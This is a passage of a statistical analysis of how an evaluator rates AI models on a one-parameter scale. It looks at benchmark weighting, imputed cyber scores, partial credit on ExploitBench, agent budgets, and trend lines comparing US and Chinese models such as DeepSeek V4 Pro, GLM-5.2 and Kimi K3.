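The fit gives an odds ratio of 14 between GPT-5.5 and V4 Pro, much higher than the ratio from the cyber benchmark alone. GPT-5.5 solved 71% of that benchmark's tasks (odds of 2.45) and V4 Pro solved 32% (odds of 0.47), a ratio of about 5. The ratio is about 4.5 on PortBench and 4.4 on ARC-AGI-2, and lower on every other benchmark except OTIS-AIME-2025, where GPT-5.5's perfect score makes its odds infinite. Averaging the scores with equal weight for each domain gives 83% for GPT-5.5 and 63% for V4 Pro, an odds ratio of only 2.9.

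The discrepancy arises mostly because odds calculated from average scores understate the gap between models when tasks differ in difficulty. V4 Pro solves nearly all the mathematics problems but only a third of the cyber challenges, so difficulty varies widely across the pooled tasks. The same effect could by itself explain the discrepancy within CTF-Archive-Diamond. If the difficulties of its tasks follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of roughly 350 points, which is plausible for competition challenges, two models 460 points apart would score about 32% and 71%.

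The spread of task difficulties doesn't plausibly explain the scores on every benchmark. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real faults in open-source software, GPT-5.5 scores 81% and V4 Pro 74%. For a 460-point gap to produce scores this close, the standard deviation of the difficulties would have to be nearly 2,000 points, and almost every task would be either trivial or hopeless for both models. Allowing for sampling error could lower this figure a good deal, though probably not to an ordinary value. A simpler explanation is that GPT-5.5's lead over V4 Pro is larger in some kinds of work than in others. The one-parameter model (1PL) assumes the lead is the same in all of them, so the fit produces a single compromise gap.

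The figure of 14 is therefore a poor guide to how the two models compare in cybersecurity. It could be too high or too low, and we can't tell which from the overall rating. Cyber also has little effect on an equally weighted average. If V4 Pro had matched GPT-5.5 on CTF-Archive-Diamond, with 71% instead of 32%, its average over the nine benchmarks would have risen by about 8 points to 71%, the same as Opus 4.6's. Even with the best cyber score in the table, V4 Pro would have had an overall rating of around 1,000, some 260 points behind GPT-5.5.

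The data also don't quite fit the scale's definition. The 1PL describes tasks that a model either solves or fails, but PortBench gives partial credit. In PortBench, a model rewrites command-line tools in another programming language, and CAISI scores it by the percentage of hidden test cases that the rewritten tool passes. The 1PL can still be fitted to a score such as 0.44, but the result is then no longer strictly the "odds of solving a given task". CAISI has not published how it treats these scores in the fit.

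### How much one task counts

An ordinary 1PL fit adds up the log-likelihood of every result, so a benchmark's influence grows with its number of tasks. CTF-Archive-Diamond, the one cyber benchmark, has 285 tasks, while the three mathematics benchmarks have 30, 55 and 58, or 143 in total. An ordinary fit would therefore give cyber about twice the weight of mathematics, only because it has more tasks.

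CAISI avoided this by giving equal weight to each of the five domains, and equal weight to each benchmark within a domain. It described the rule in words only. The simplest formula that matches the words multiplies each task's term by a weight w:

log L = Σ wⱼ [ xᵢⱼ ln pᵢⱼ + (1 − xᵢⱼ) ln(1 − pᵢⱼ) ]

wⱼ = 1 / (domains × benchmarks in the task's domain × tasks in its benchmark)

Apart from the weights, this is the same sum as in the worked example.

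OTIS-AIME-2025 has 30 problems and is one of three mathematics benchmarks, so each problem has a weight of 1/(5 × 3 × 30), or 1/450. If CTF-Archive-Diamond is the only cyber benchmark, each of its challenges has a weight of 1/(5 × 1 × 285), or 1/1,425, so one mathematics problem counts as much as about three cyber challenges. If the fit also included Cybench and CVE-Bench, the three benchmarks split cyber's one-fifth of the total weight, and each CTF-Archive-Diamond challenge counts for even less.

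| Rule | One OTIS-AIME problem | One CTF-Archive challenge | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task counts the same | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Equal domains, one cyber benchmark | 1/450 | 1/1,425 | 3.2 |
| Equal domains, three cyber benchmarks | 1/450 | 1/4,275 | 9.5 |

For the last row, CAISI's description leaves open how missing scores affect the weights. V4 Pro has a published score on only one of the three cyber benchmarks. If the weights are fixed in advance, the weight of the two missing benchmarks is lost, and cyber counts for a third as much as mathematics in V4 Pro's rating. If CAISI rescales the weights for each model, cyber keeps its full fifth. "Equal weight" could describe either procedure, and they would give V4 Pro somewhat different ratings.

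At the best fit, a model's weighted total of successes equals the total expected under the 1PL. If the 1PL is true, every task reflects the same gap between two models, so any sensible weights would give about the same estimate, and an unweighted sum would give the most precise one. Weights change the estimate when models are good at different kinds of tasks.

Suppose a mathematics benchmark has 30 tasks, a cyber benchmark has 285, and results from other models have put all 315 tasks at the same difficulty. Model M solves 24 of the mathematics tasks (80%) and 114 of the cyber tasks (40%), while Model C solves 12 (40%) and 171 (60%). If every task counts equally, M has solved 138 tasks and C has solved 183, which puts C 100 points ahead. If each benchmark counts equally, M averages 60% and C averages 50%, which puts M 70 points ahead. Both calculations are correct, and choosing between them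 means deciding how much each benchmark should count, which further testing cannot settle.

So the choice of weights is a judgement about what "capability" means. CAISI judges that a general-purpose model should be good at all five kinds of work, which seems reasonable for a report about overall progress. A bank that worries about intrusions would put nearly all the weight on cyber. Someone else might ask why abstract reasoning, measured by one set of visual puzzles, deserves as much weight as all of software engineering. Lewis (2026) argues more broadly in *General capability* that every measure we have is of something related to AI capability but clearly not identical to it, so there is no natural unit for how much better one model is than another.

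Equal weighting also makes the result less precise. In the example, the 30 mathematics problems carry half the weight, so luck on any of them has a large effect. The 315 weighted tasks give a result about as precise as 109 tasks that each counted the same. CAISI has not explained how it calculated its intervals, so it's hard to know whether ±28 accounts for this loss of precision. It doesn't include the uncertainty about which weights to use.

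### The tasks V4 Pro never attempted

CAISI imputed V4 Pro's 32% score on CTF-Archive-Diamond, meaning it estimated the score from a subset of the 285 tasks. It did not say how large the subset was, how it chose the tasks or why it did not run the rest.

The method is the one that filled in the missing scores of models X and Z in the worked example, applied task by task. The subset gives V4 Pro's ability θ, other models' results give each task's difficulty δ, and the estimated score is

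( successes on attempted tasks + Σ σ(θ − δⱼ) over the other tasks ) / 285

This estimate is better than the raw percentage on the subset. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 135 of the benchmark's 285 tasks are easy, the other 150 are 400 points harder, and the subset has 80 easy tasks and 20 hard ones. A model rated equal to the easy tasks would solve half of those and 9% of the hard ones, or about 42 of the 100. Under the 1PL, it would solve about 39 of the remaining 185 tasks, 55 easy and 130 hard, so its estimated score on the full benchmark is 81 out of 285, or 28%. The raw 42% is much too high because the subset has a larger share of easy tasks than the full benchmark.

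There is good evidence that subsets can work. In *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-Based Evaluation*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) use the 1PL to pick the most informative questions for each language model, and they have built the procedure into Stanford's HELM evaluation framework. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, questions chosen for their statistical properties recovered full benchmark scores with less error than random subsets of the same size. How far to trust the 32% depends partly on whether CAISI chose its subset this way or simply used what had finished running.

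The estimate assumes that the tasks missing from V4 Pro's results are hard for it in the same way as for the other models. If V4 Pro is unusually weak at, say, cryptography challenges, and the subset contained few of them, the estimate will be too high. It will also be too high if tasks are missing because V4 Pro failed to complete them properly, for instance by taking too long.

It is also unclear which ability estimate, θ, went into the formula. If θ was estimated from the cyber tasks alone, the 32% is a cyber result, though a noisy one. If θ was the overall ability of 800, the 32% also reflects V4 Pro's strong mathematics results. That would probably inflate its cyber score, because V4 Pro does better in mathematics than in cyber relative to Opus 4.6.

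The rating of 800 need not depend on any of this, because a 1PL fit can leave out tasks that a model did not attempt. The problem affects comparisons that use the 32% directly. When CAISI repeated the figure in July, it gave standard errors of about 3 points for the other models on this benchmark and none for V4 Pro. If the true score were 5 points higher or lower, the odds ratio with GPT-5.5 would be 4.2 or 6.6, respectively, instead of 5. It seems safe to conclude that V4 Pro trails GPT-5.5 by a wide margin, but its score is too uncertain to establish an exact tie with GPT-5.4 mini.

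### Two months behind, or eight

The choice of benchmarks was more disputed than the ratings. CAISI compared its own results with those in DeepSeek's technical report and wrote that, on DeepSeek's data, V4 Pro looks about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. On CAISI's scale, V4 Pro is 199 points below Opus 4.6, which means Opus 4.6 has about three times V4 Pro's odds of solving a task. DeepSeek's data imply roughly equal odds, a difference that corresponds to six months of progress.

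The two-month figure is CAISI's reading, and DeepSeek's own estimate was more modest. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company wrote that V4 Pro falls slightly short of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on reasoning benchmarks, which suggests a lag of "approximately 3 to 6 months". Its comparison table looks closer to parity. On the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, V4 Pro scores 93.5% and Opus 4.6 scores 88.8%. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, where models work at a command line, V4 Pro scores 67.9%, Opus 4.6 65.4% and GPT-5.4 75.1%. The table includes no cyber benchmark, so DeepSeek provides no cyber figure to compare with CAISI's.

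DeepSeek and CAISI did not always find the same gap between models when they ran the same benchmark. They agree on GPQA-Diamond, where V4 Pro scores 90% in both reports. On SWE-Bench Verified, *DeepSeek-V4* reports V4 Pro and Opus 4.6 as nearly tied, at 80.6% and 80.8%, while CAISI measured 74% and 79%. CAISI says its scores on this benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in prompts, in the software that runs the model as an agent, and in how much text the model may process. But V4 Pro scored nearly 7 points lower in CAISI's test, while Opus 4.6 scored only about 2 points lower. Some of the disagreement is therefore about how to run a test, and choosing different benchmarks would not resolve it.

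The choice of benchmarks still matters a great deal. V4 Pro beats Opus 4.6 on four of CAISI's nine benchmarks: the three in mathematics and FrontierScience. Its deficit comes almost entirely from CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, where it trails by 14 to 17 points. Without those three benchmarks, and with the remaining three domains weighted equally, V4 Pro averages 84.1% and Opus 4.6 averages 84.7%. CAISI built CTF-Archive-Diamond and PortBench itself. Outsiders can't rerun PortBench, which is private, or download the ARC-AGI-2 set that CAISI used.

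A suspicious reader will conclude that a US agency has found US models to be best on tests that the agency wrote. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* says that CAISI "likely has its own political agenda". CAISI's 2025 announcement gives such a reader more reason for suspicion, because it quotes the Secretary of Commerce, whose department includes CAISI, as saying that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind".

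The first of CAISI's two replies is that it committed to its benchmark suite beforehand and did not select benchmarks based on results. If one takes CAISI's word for it, that answers the charge of cherry-picking, but a suite fixed in advance can still suit some models better than others. The commitment also doesn't cover how CAISI presents the results. According to its caption, the chart that CAISI placed next to DeepSeek's results shows suite benchmarks on which V4 Pro lags.

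The second reply is that contamination may explain the gap. When test questions are public, a model may have seen the answers in training, and its score overstates what it can do on new problems. PortBench and the semi-private ARC-AGI-2 set are held out, so a higher score on public tests than on these two is what one would expect from contamination, or from heavy tuning toward well-known benchmarks. This is a strong argument for those two benchmarks, but it doesn't extend to the cyber result, because CTF-Archive-Diamond draws on pwn.college's *CTF Archive*, an open-source collection of past competition challenges that any developer could have trained on. There is no sign that OpenAI's lead here comes from such training, but the challenges weren't held out, so it remains possible.

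Differences in difficulty could explain the pattern more simply. Every model in the table scores at least 90% on the mathematics benchmarks, which leaves little room for a gap. The three benchmarks with wide gaps are the only three on which V4 Pro scores below 50%, and hard tests show wider gaps whoever writes them. ARC-AGI-2 comes from the ARC Prize Foundation, not CAISI, yet V4 Pro trails by about as much there as on the tests CAISI built. On balance, the gap is unlikely to result from CAISI having written some of the tests, though its size on a scale of five equal domains still depends on CAISI's choices.

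Estimates made by other methods mostly fall between two and eight months, closer to eight. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* describes DeepSeek's own admission of a three-to-six-month lag as broadly consistent with estimates of a seven-month US lead. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* says the lag feels longer than DeepSeek conceded. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* makes a slightly different comparison, between open and closed models, and puts that gap at four to eight months based on external data.

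The AI researcher Håvard Tveit Ihle measures that gap without a common scale, as the time between a closed model first passing a score on a benchmark and an open model passing the same score. He had expected V4 to shorten the gap more than it did in early results. He also found CAISI's ARC-AGI-2 scores awkward to include, because CAISI ran the models under different conditions from those used for the other results on that benchmark.

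Sources agree less about the trend over time. The Decoder reads CAISI's chart as showing a widening gap, and contrasts it with an index from the independent tester Artificial Analysis, where the gap between US and Chinese models has held fairly steady. CAISI itself says only that the US frontier tends to lead by roughly eight months. DeepSeek released an upgraded V4 Pro in August, according to China Daily's *China's DeepSeek upgrades its V4 Pro model* (2026), but the rating of 800 is for the version CAISI tested in April.

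Outsiders could settle some of these questions with the table of results and the fitting procedure, even without the private tasks. In May CAISI promised a more in-depth account of its method "in the near future", but none seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The handbook by Keller and colleagues, which CAISI co-published, is a separate work on statistical models for benchmarks in general. The fullest description since May is a one-page appendix to the July assessment of GLM-5.2, in which CAISI repeats the 1PL formula but leaves out the sentence about weights.

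## GLM-5.2, July 2026: a scale for cyber alone

Cyber was only one of the five domains behind DeepSeek V4 Pro's rating of 800, so the rating is a poor measure of how good the model is at hacking. CAISI's next assessment covered GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai. To rate cyber capability separately, CAISI fitted two one-parameter models (1PLs), one to results from all domains and one to cyber results alone.

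Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI (2026) published its findings on 17 July. CAISI found the model similar overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and similar in cyber to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February 2026. It judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the highest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at its release. Z.ai had reported no cyber results, so unlike with DeepSeek, there were no developer scores to compare with CAISI's.

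### Why the two charts don't line up

A 400-point difference means a tenfold change in odds on both charts, but each fit has its own arbitrary zero, so GLM-5.2's scores on the two charts can't be compared.

Gaps between models are also hard to compare across the charts. A 200-point gap means about three times the odds on the tasks a chart covers, which are cyber tasks on one chart and the whole mixture on the other. The size of a gap depends on how consistently stronger models beat weaker ones. If results are more consistent on cyber tasks than on the mixture, the same year of progress will cover more points on the cyber chart. A steeper cyber line could therefore come from the choice of tasks rather than faster progress in hacking.

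The US model closest to GLM-5.2 was GPT-5.2 on the overall chart and Opus 4.6 on the cyber chart. These matches can be safely compared because they don't depend on where each scale sets its zero. They put GLM-5.2 about six months behind overall and four months behind in cyber, which suggests that cyber was a relative strength. Software engineering was a weakness, with GLM-5.2 scoring 42% on PortBench, where Opus 4.6 had scored 60% in May.

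Still, a two-month difference is small. Irregular's separate report, *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, puts the model's cyber capability in a similar range to GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. If those three are close in cyber capability, slightly different results could have matched GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.2 on both charts. The match with Opus 4.6 does have independent support, because UK AISI found the two models similar on its narrow cyber tasks.

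The two charts also share data. The overall fit used 15 benchmarks, and CAISI's descriptions name exactly 15 capability benchmarks, including the four in the cyber fit. A good cyber result therefore raises a model on both charts. Since May, CAISI had also added ExploitBench and dropped the ARC-AGI-2 visual puzzles, so V4 Pro's 800 isn't comparable with the scores on either July chart.

### Two new benchmarks and two old ones

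The cyber fit pools four benchmarks. The sizes below are those of the full benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Contents | Tasks | Score on each task |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Known vulnerabilities in V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome | 41 | Share of 16 capability flags |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Difficult capture-the-flag challenges | 285 | Solved or not |
| Cybench | Capture-the-flag challenges from four competitions | 40 | Solved or not |
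| CVE-Bench | Web applications with known vulnerabilities | 40 | Exploited or not |

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) measures how far a model gets before it fails, because a pass-or-fail benchmark gives the same score to a model that can only crash a program and one that can nearly take it over. For each task, the model receives a vulnerable version of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and tries to build the most powerful exploit it can. Automatic checks award up to 16 flags in five tiers: two for reaching the faulty code, three for triggering the fault, four for limited access to memory inside V8's protective sandbox, five for access beyond the sandbox, and two for taking control of the program. The last flag is for arbitrary code execution, which means running any code the attacker chooses.

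CAISI reports no scores for GLM-5.2 on Cybench and CVE-Bench, which it calls "historical" benchmarks. They extend the scale to older models, because the new benchmarks are too hard to separate those models. Even among the models of spring 2026, Lee and Brumley found that Claude Haiku 4.5 triggered the fault in only 5 of the 41 vulnerabilities and never got further. Cybench can separate weaker models. In Stanford AIMS Lab's table of eight older models, scores range from 7% for Llama 3 70B to 26% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with partial credit for subtasks. But Epoch AI considers Mythos Preview to have essentially saturated Cybench.

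Linking the old and new benchmarks requires models of middling ability. CAISI doesn't list which models attempted which benchmarks, so an outsider can't count the links. If a bad link made the fit underestimate the new benchmarks' difficulty relative to the old ones by 100 points, every recent model with results only on the new benchmarks would be rated 100 points too low, and progress over time would look too slow.

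These are the scores on the two current benchmarks. The plus-or-minus figures are standard errors, which are about half as wide as 95% intervals.

| Model | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% ± 0.9 | 39.3% ± 2.9 |
| Opus 4.8 | 38.1% ± 1.1 | 48.4% ± 3.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% ± 1.1 | 70.5% ± 2.7 |
| Mythos Preview | 57.2% ± 1.1 | 65.6% ± 2.8 |

GLM-5.2 scores lowest on both ExploitBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond, so its rank behind these three US models doesn't depend on how the ratings are fitted, though the size of the gap does. CAISI printed each model's rating in May, but in July it showed the cyber ratings only as dots on a chart. Converting the percentages directly into odds puts GPT-5.5 ahead of GLM-5.2 by 161 points on ExploitBench and 227 on CTF-Archive-Diamond. Both figures are probably too low, because averages understate gaps when tasks differ in difficulty.

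The table has no column for Opus 4.6, the model that matters most to the headline. That model's only cyber score in CAISI's May table is 46% on CTF-Archive-Diamond, nearly 7 percentage points above GLM-5.2. The gap converts directly to about 48 Elo-style points, and because each score has a standard error of around 3 percentage points, it could be due to chance. "Similar" is therefore a fair description of the results on this one benchmark. Readers have to judge from the chart whether it also holds on ExploitBench.

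### Partial credit in a pass-or-fail model

ExploitBench gives partial credit, which raises the same difficulty as PortBench did in May. GLM-5.2 captured an average of 3.4 flags out of 16, a score of about 0.21, and it's not obvious whether that counts as a success. CAISI writes only that it fitted the 1PL to a matrix of "benchmark question/task scores". There are several ways to fit a partial score, and they can give quite different ratings.

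One approach is to set a threshold and count everything above it as success. The choice of threshold then matters a great deal, as Lee and Brumley's results for two models show. The table shows on how many of the 41 vulnerabilities each model reached a given level in at least one of three runs. The last column converts the two counts into a gap, treating all 41 as equally hard.

| Threshold for success | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Implied gap |
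|---|---|---|---|
| Triggers the fault | 37 | 27 | 272 points |
| Limited memory access | 35 | 13 | 440 points |
| Access beyond the sandbox | 21 | 2 | 524 points |
| Control of the program | 18 | 1 | 598 points |
| Arbitrary code execution | 18 | 0 | infinite |

The lower rows are noisy. One more success for GPT-5.5 in the fourth row would cut the gap from 598 points to 473. But the threshold clearly has a large effect, and a strict one discards most of the information ExploitBench is designed to collect. If success had been defined as code execution, eight of the nine models in these runs would have scored zero.

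Another option is to keep the fractions and put them straight into the log-likelihood. A task on which a model captured a quarter of the flags would then contribute

0.25 ln p + 0.75 ln(1 − p)

as though a quarter of an attempt had succeeded. A computer can maximise this without difficulty. The trouble is that p is no longer the probability of an event. A model that captures 8 flags on every vulnerability gets the same ability as one that captures all 16 on half of them and none on the rest, although only the latter ever takes control of a program. A 400-point gap would mean a tenfold difference in the ratio of flags captured to flags missed, which is a less natural quantity than the odds of solving a task.

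Easy flags also compress the gaps under this treatment. Lee and Brumley regard reaching the faulty code as a floor rather than a result, because the model is given the patch. Each of their nine models reached it on at least 38 of the 41 vulnerabilities. If the models in CAISI's table always captured both of those flags, the flags contributed 12.5 percentage points to each score. Without them, GLM-5.2's score would fall to 10% and Mythos Preview's to 51%, and the gap between the two models would grow from 276 points to 386.

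A fit that treats each of the 656 flags (41 × 16) as a separate task, either captured or missed, avoids this problem. The coverage flags would be rated as easy and have little effect on the ability estimates. This approach suits the form of the 1PL best. However, the likelihood multiplies the probabilities of all results together, which is valid only if the results are independent once ability and difficulty are known. On ExploitBench, each tier enables the next, so a model that can't trigger a fault will normally miss all 11 flags in the higher tiers as well. The fit would count that one failure as many separate pieces of evidence, making the confidence intervals too narrow.

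CAISI's table seems to understate its standard errors by treating results on the same vulnerability as independent. For GLM-5.2's score of 21.4%, the standard error of 0.9 is what one gets by counting 16 flags on 41 vulnerabilities in three runs as 1,968 independent results. The same calculation reproduces the 1.1 for each of the other models. CAISI doesn't state how many runs it made, so this is an inference, and the fit may handle the flags differently from the table. If scores on individual vulnerabilities had a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, which is a guess, the standard error for performance on vulnerabilities of this kind would be nearly 5 points. Six days after CAISI published its assessment, UK AISI / CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a score of 24% on the same benchmark and did not explain the difference. This discrepancy is small, but it also suggests that 0.9 is too low.

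CAISI mentions only the 1PL, but Geoff Masters's partial credit model, from 1982, suits this kind of test. It extends the Rasch model to tasks with ordered steps and gives each step its own difficulty. The odds of finishing on one step instead of the step below are e^(θ − δ), so 400 points still mean a tenfold change in odds, but for each step. The model would need some adaptation, because ExploitBench's flags don't form a single strict sequence within each tier.

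How CAISI treats flags also affects each benchmark's weight. In May it weighted every benchmark within a domain equally, but it published no weighting rule for the July cyber fit. For a model with results on all four benchmarks, the obvious candidate rules would divide the weight as follows.

| Rule | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cybench | CVE-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every task counts the same | 10% | 70% | 10% | 10% |
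| Every flag counts as a task | 64% | 28% | 4% | 4% |
| Every benchmark counts the same | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

Depending on the weighting rule, the scale mainly measures skill at competition puzzles or skill at exploiting a browser engine. GLM-5.2 trails the three US models in the table of scores on both, so no weighting would put it ahead of them. But Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 could swap ranks, since each leads on one benchmark. The weights could also change GLM-5.2's position relative to Opus 4.6, the comparison CAISI put in its summary.

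According to NIST, the handbook that CAISI helped publish argues that evaluations are more valid when evaluators explicitly adopt a statistical model. CAISI does so here with the formula σ(θ − δ), but its assessment doesn't report the weights, the treatment of fractions, any prior, or the number of models in the cyber fit. It gives the number of models only for the overall chart, which includes 35.

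### The conditions behind the number

An ability estimate describes a model together with the software and budget that the evaluator gave it. CAISI ran its agentic tests with ReAct, a simple agent program in which the model alternates between reasoning and using tools, and it kept this program the same for all models. On CTF-Archive-Diamond, each attempt had a budget of one million weighted tokens. (A token is a fragment of text, often a short word or part of a longer one.) The formula is

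weighted tokens = output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input

Output is what the model writes, including its reasoning. Unique input is text it reads for the first time. Total input is much larger, because an agent rereads the whole history of its attempt at every step. The weights resemble relative prices, so the budget is roughly a cap on cost at standard prices. For GPT-5.4 mini, one of the models in CAISI's May evaluation, OpenAI charged 17% of the output price for new input and 1.7% for input it had already stored.

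Rereading can use most of the budget even though its weight is only 0.02. A model that writes 2,000 tokens per step and receives 3,000 new ones from its tools uses up its budget after about 117 steps, with about two thirds of it going to rereading. A model that writes 4,000 tokens per step runs out after about 90 steps. The wordier model will get a lower θ unless its longer reasoning makes each step more useful.

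ExploitBench allows 300 messages per task, whatever their length. Lee and Brumley chose to count messages because a cost limit penalises models with expensive tokens, and a time limit penalises models on slow servers. Spending therefore varied widely in their main runs, where an average attempt cost $204 with Mythos Preview, $51 with GPT-5.5 and about $6 with GLM-5.1, the predecessor of GLM-5.2. The cyber fit pools ExploitBench with CTF-Archive-Diamond, where long reasoning does count against a model's budget. For ExploitGym, another benchmark of exploit development, Z.ai's model page *GLM-5.3* describes time limits of two and six hours, adjusted for how fast each model produces text. Each of these budgets affects models that think at length differently from models that work in many quick steps.

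CAISI also ran ExploitBench with automatic nudges. In the original benchmark, these are messages that prompt the model to submit its work if it hasn't done so for a while, to consolidate once it has used three quarters of its turns, and to continue if it stops early. Their effect varies a lot by model. Lee and Brumley found that with nudges, GPT-5.5 gained limited memory access on 22 vulnerabilities instead of 13, while Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 16 to 8, partly because more of its runs ended in technical errors. GLM-5.1 stayed at 3. Lee and Brumley excluded nudged runs from their headline results to avoid mixing hacking skill with willingness to follow instructions. CAISI's scores mix the two, though nudging is arguably closer to what a determined user would do.

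Running every model in the same agent program makes the comparison fairer, but it may understate what some models can do. When Lee and Brumley ran GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's own agent software, it gained limited memory access on 20 vulnerabilities, up from 13 in the plain setup, at a fifth of the cost. It also achieved code execution once, which it had not done in the plain setup.

CAISI tested Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 without their system-level safeguards, the filters that developers run around the public versions to block dangerous requests. Every model kept the refusals it had learned in training. Disabling the filters is right for measuring what models can do, since a blocked request would otherwise look like a lack of skill. But the chart therefore overstates how much help an ordinary customer could get from the US models relative to GLM-5.2, which anyone can run without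 added filters. CAISI checked refusals separately on ten ExploitBench tasks, with the safeguards that a public user would meet, and GLM-5.2 never refused.

CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers with each parameter compressed from 16 bits to 8, because Z.ai appears to serve the model to customers that way. To rule out errors and a serious loss of quality from compression, CAISI reproduced Z.ai's scores on GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions, and AIME 2026, a set of mathematics questions. The check is weaker evidence about attempts that run for hundreds of steps, where small errors have more chance to build up.

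### Fitting the trend line

CAISI plots each model's ability against its release date and draws a line through each country's frontier models. It counts a model as frontier if its ability exceeds that of every earlier model from the same country, so a Chinese model can be on the Chinese frontier while well below the American one. Other models appear as open circles and don't affect the line.

The line starts with o1, which OpenAI introduced in late 2024, because from that point frontier models could reason at length before answering. Including earlier models would mean forcing one straight line through what may be two different periods. The line itself is an ordinary least-squares fit,

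ability = a + b × date

with a and b chosen to make the sum of the squared vertical distances between the models and the line as small as possible. The slope b is the rate of progress in points per month.

The line is fitted only to record-setting models, so it will tend to sit slightly above the true frontier. Each ability estimate contains some error, and a model whose ability is overestimated is more likely to set a record. Least squares also weights every model equally, however wide its confidence interval.

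Around each line CAISI shades a 95% Working–Hotelling band, whose edges at date t are

a + b t ± W s √( 1/n + (t − t̄)² / Σ(tᵢ − t̄)² )

Here n is the number of frontier models, t̄ is their average release date, and s measures how far they scatter around the line. The multiplier W is the square root of 2F, where F is the 95th percentile of an F-distribution with 2 and n − 2 degrees of freedom. With ten models, W is 2.99. An ordinary 95% interval for the line's height at a single date would use 2.31. The band is about 30% wider because it is designed to contain the true line along its entire length 95% of the time, if the assumptions behind the fit hold.

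The band shows the uncertainty in the fitted line, not the scatter of models around it, so individual models can fall outside it. It is narrowest at the average date and widens toward both ends. With ten models spaced evenly in time, it is nearly twice as wide at the latest model as in the middle, and the latest models are the ones people want to compare. The band also leaves out errors that many models share. If a weak link had moved all the recent models down by 100 points, they could still lie close to a line, and the band would stay narrow around the wrong slope.

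### Turning points into months

CAISI gives no formula for converting a difference in ability into a lag in months. In May it matched V4 Pro to GPT-5 and counted the time between their releases. In July it named the matching models and their release dates but did not calculate the lag. Opus 4.6 came out in February and GLM-5.2 in June, which makes the lag four months.

This method is sensitive to small differences because the US frontier moves in jumps. A slightly lower estimate for GLM-5.2 could have made Opus 4.5, from November 2025, the nearest match, increasing the lag from four months to seven. UK AISI compared GLM-5.2 with both Opus 4.5 and the current nearest match, on different kinds of test.

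A smoother method uses the US trend line to find the date when it passed the new model's ability θ, which is (θ − a)/b. In an invented example, ten US frontier models came out at two-month intervals from January 2025 to July 2026, and their trend line is at 1,000 points at the start of January 2026 and rises by 40 points a month. A Chinese model released in mid-June 2026 has an ability of 1,060. The US line reached 1,060 in mid-February, so the lag is four months. The vertical gap gives the same answer, because the line is at 1,220 in mid-June, 160 points above the Chinese model, and takes four months to rise that far.

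A lag of "about four months" estimated from data like these could easily be two or six. If the ten models scatter around their line with s = 60 points, the band in mid-February extends 72 points either way, or nearly two months. An error of 30 points in the Chinese model's own ability adds about three weeks either way. The lag also depends on the slope. If the frontier rose by 30 points a month, the same 160-point gap would be over five months, and at 60 points a month it would be less than three.

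A Chinese model's estimated lag also depends on which US models are included. CAISI's May chart compared "publicly released" models. The July caption omits those words, and the July tables include Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to selected partners. Adding such a strong, recent model would make the US line steeper and raise its latest part. This could change a Chinese model's lag even if its own results and those of the model it matches stayed the same.

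GLM-5.2's four-month lag behind Opus 4.6 doesn't predict how long open-weight models would take to match Mythos Preview, announced in April. Mythos Preview was well ahead of Opus 4.6, so matching it could take longer. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on 14 August. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, write that this model, like Mythos Preview, is strong at building complete exploits on its own, and they cite a September assessment in which CAISI found it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. They work for Anthropic, which sells competing models, and they do not call the two models equal. If the two are roughly comparable, the lag in August was again about four months.

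## Kimi K3, July 2026: a position estimated from one benchmark

The cyber scale in CAISI's GLM-5.2 report pooled four benchmarks. Six days after that report, on 23 July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI published a preliminary joint assessment that placed another Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, on the scale using only ExploitBench. Moonshot had released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI write that "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup" restricted them to a selection of cyber tests, but they don't specify what those were. CAISI had run GLM-5.2 on its own servers, which it presumably couldn't do with Kimi K3 because the weights weren't yet public.

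Kimi K3 has a wider confidence interval than the other models on the chart because they all have results on more tasks and more kinds of cyber work. The chart shows Kimi K3's position as a dot. The text gives no number for that position, but it does give ExploitBench scores, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* adds the decimals from the chart. The last column below converts the scores directly into odds, as if all 41 tasks were equally hard.

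| Model | Share of flags captured | Arbitrary code execution | Gap to Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 24.4% | 0 of 41 | 67 points below |
| Kimi K3 | 32.2% | 0 of 41 | – |
| Strongest US models (average) | 76.2% | 20 of 41 | 332 points above |

A model that reached and triggered every fault but got no further would capture 5 of the 16 flags on each and score 31%. Kimi K3's score is about the same, though its results are surely more mixed.

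### Using difficulties that other models supplied

In the worked example, models X and Z each attempted one benchmark, and model Y connected the two. Kimi K3 is in the same situation as X. GLM-5.2, Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 all have published scores on both ExploitBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond, so their results help to fix how hard the ExploitBench tasks are relative to the rest of the scale. Once every difficulty δⱼ has a value, Kimi K3's ability θ is the only unknown left. The fitting program adjusts θ until the expected total matches the actual one:

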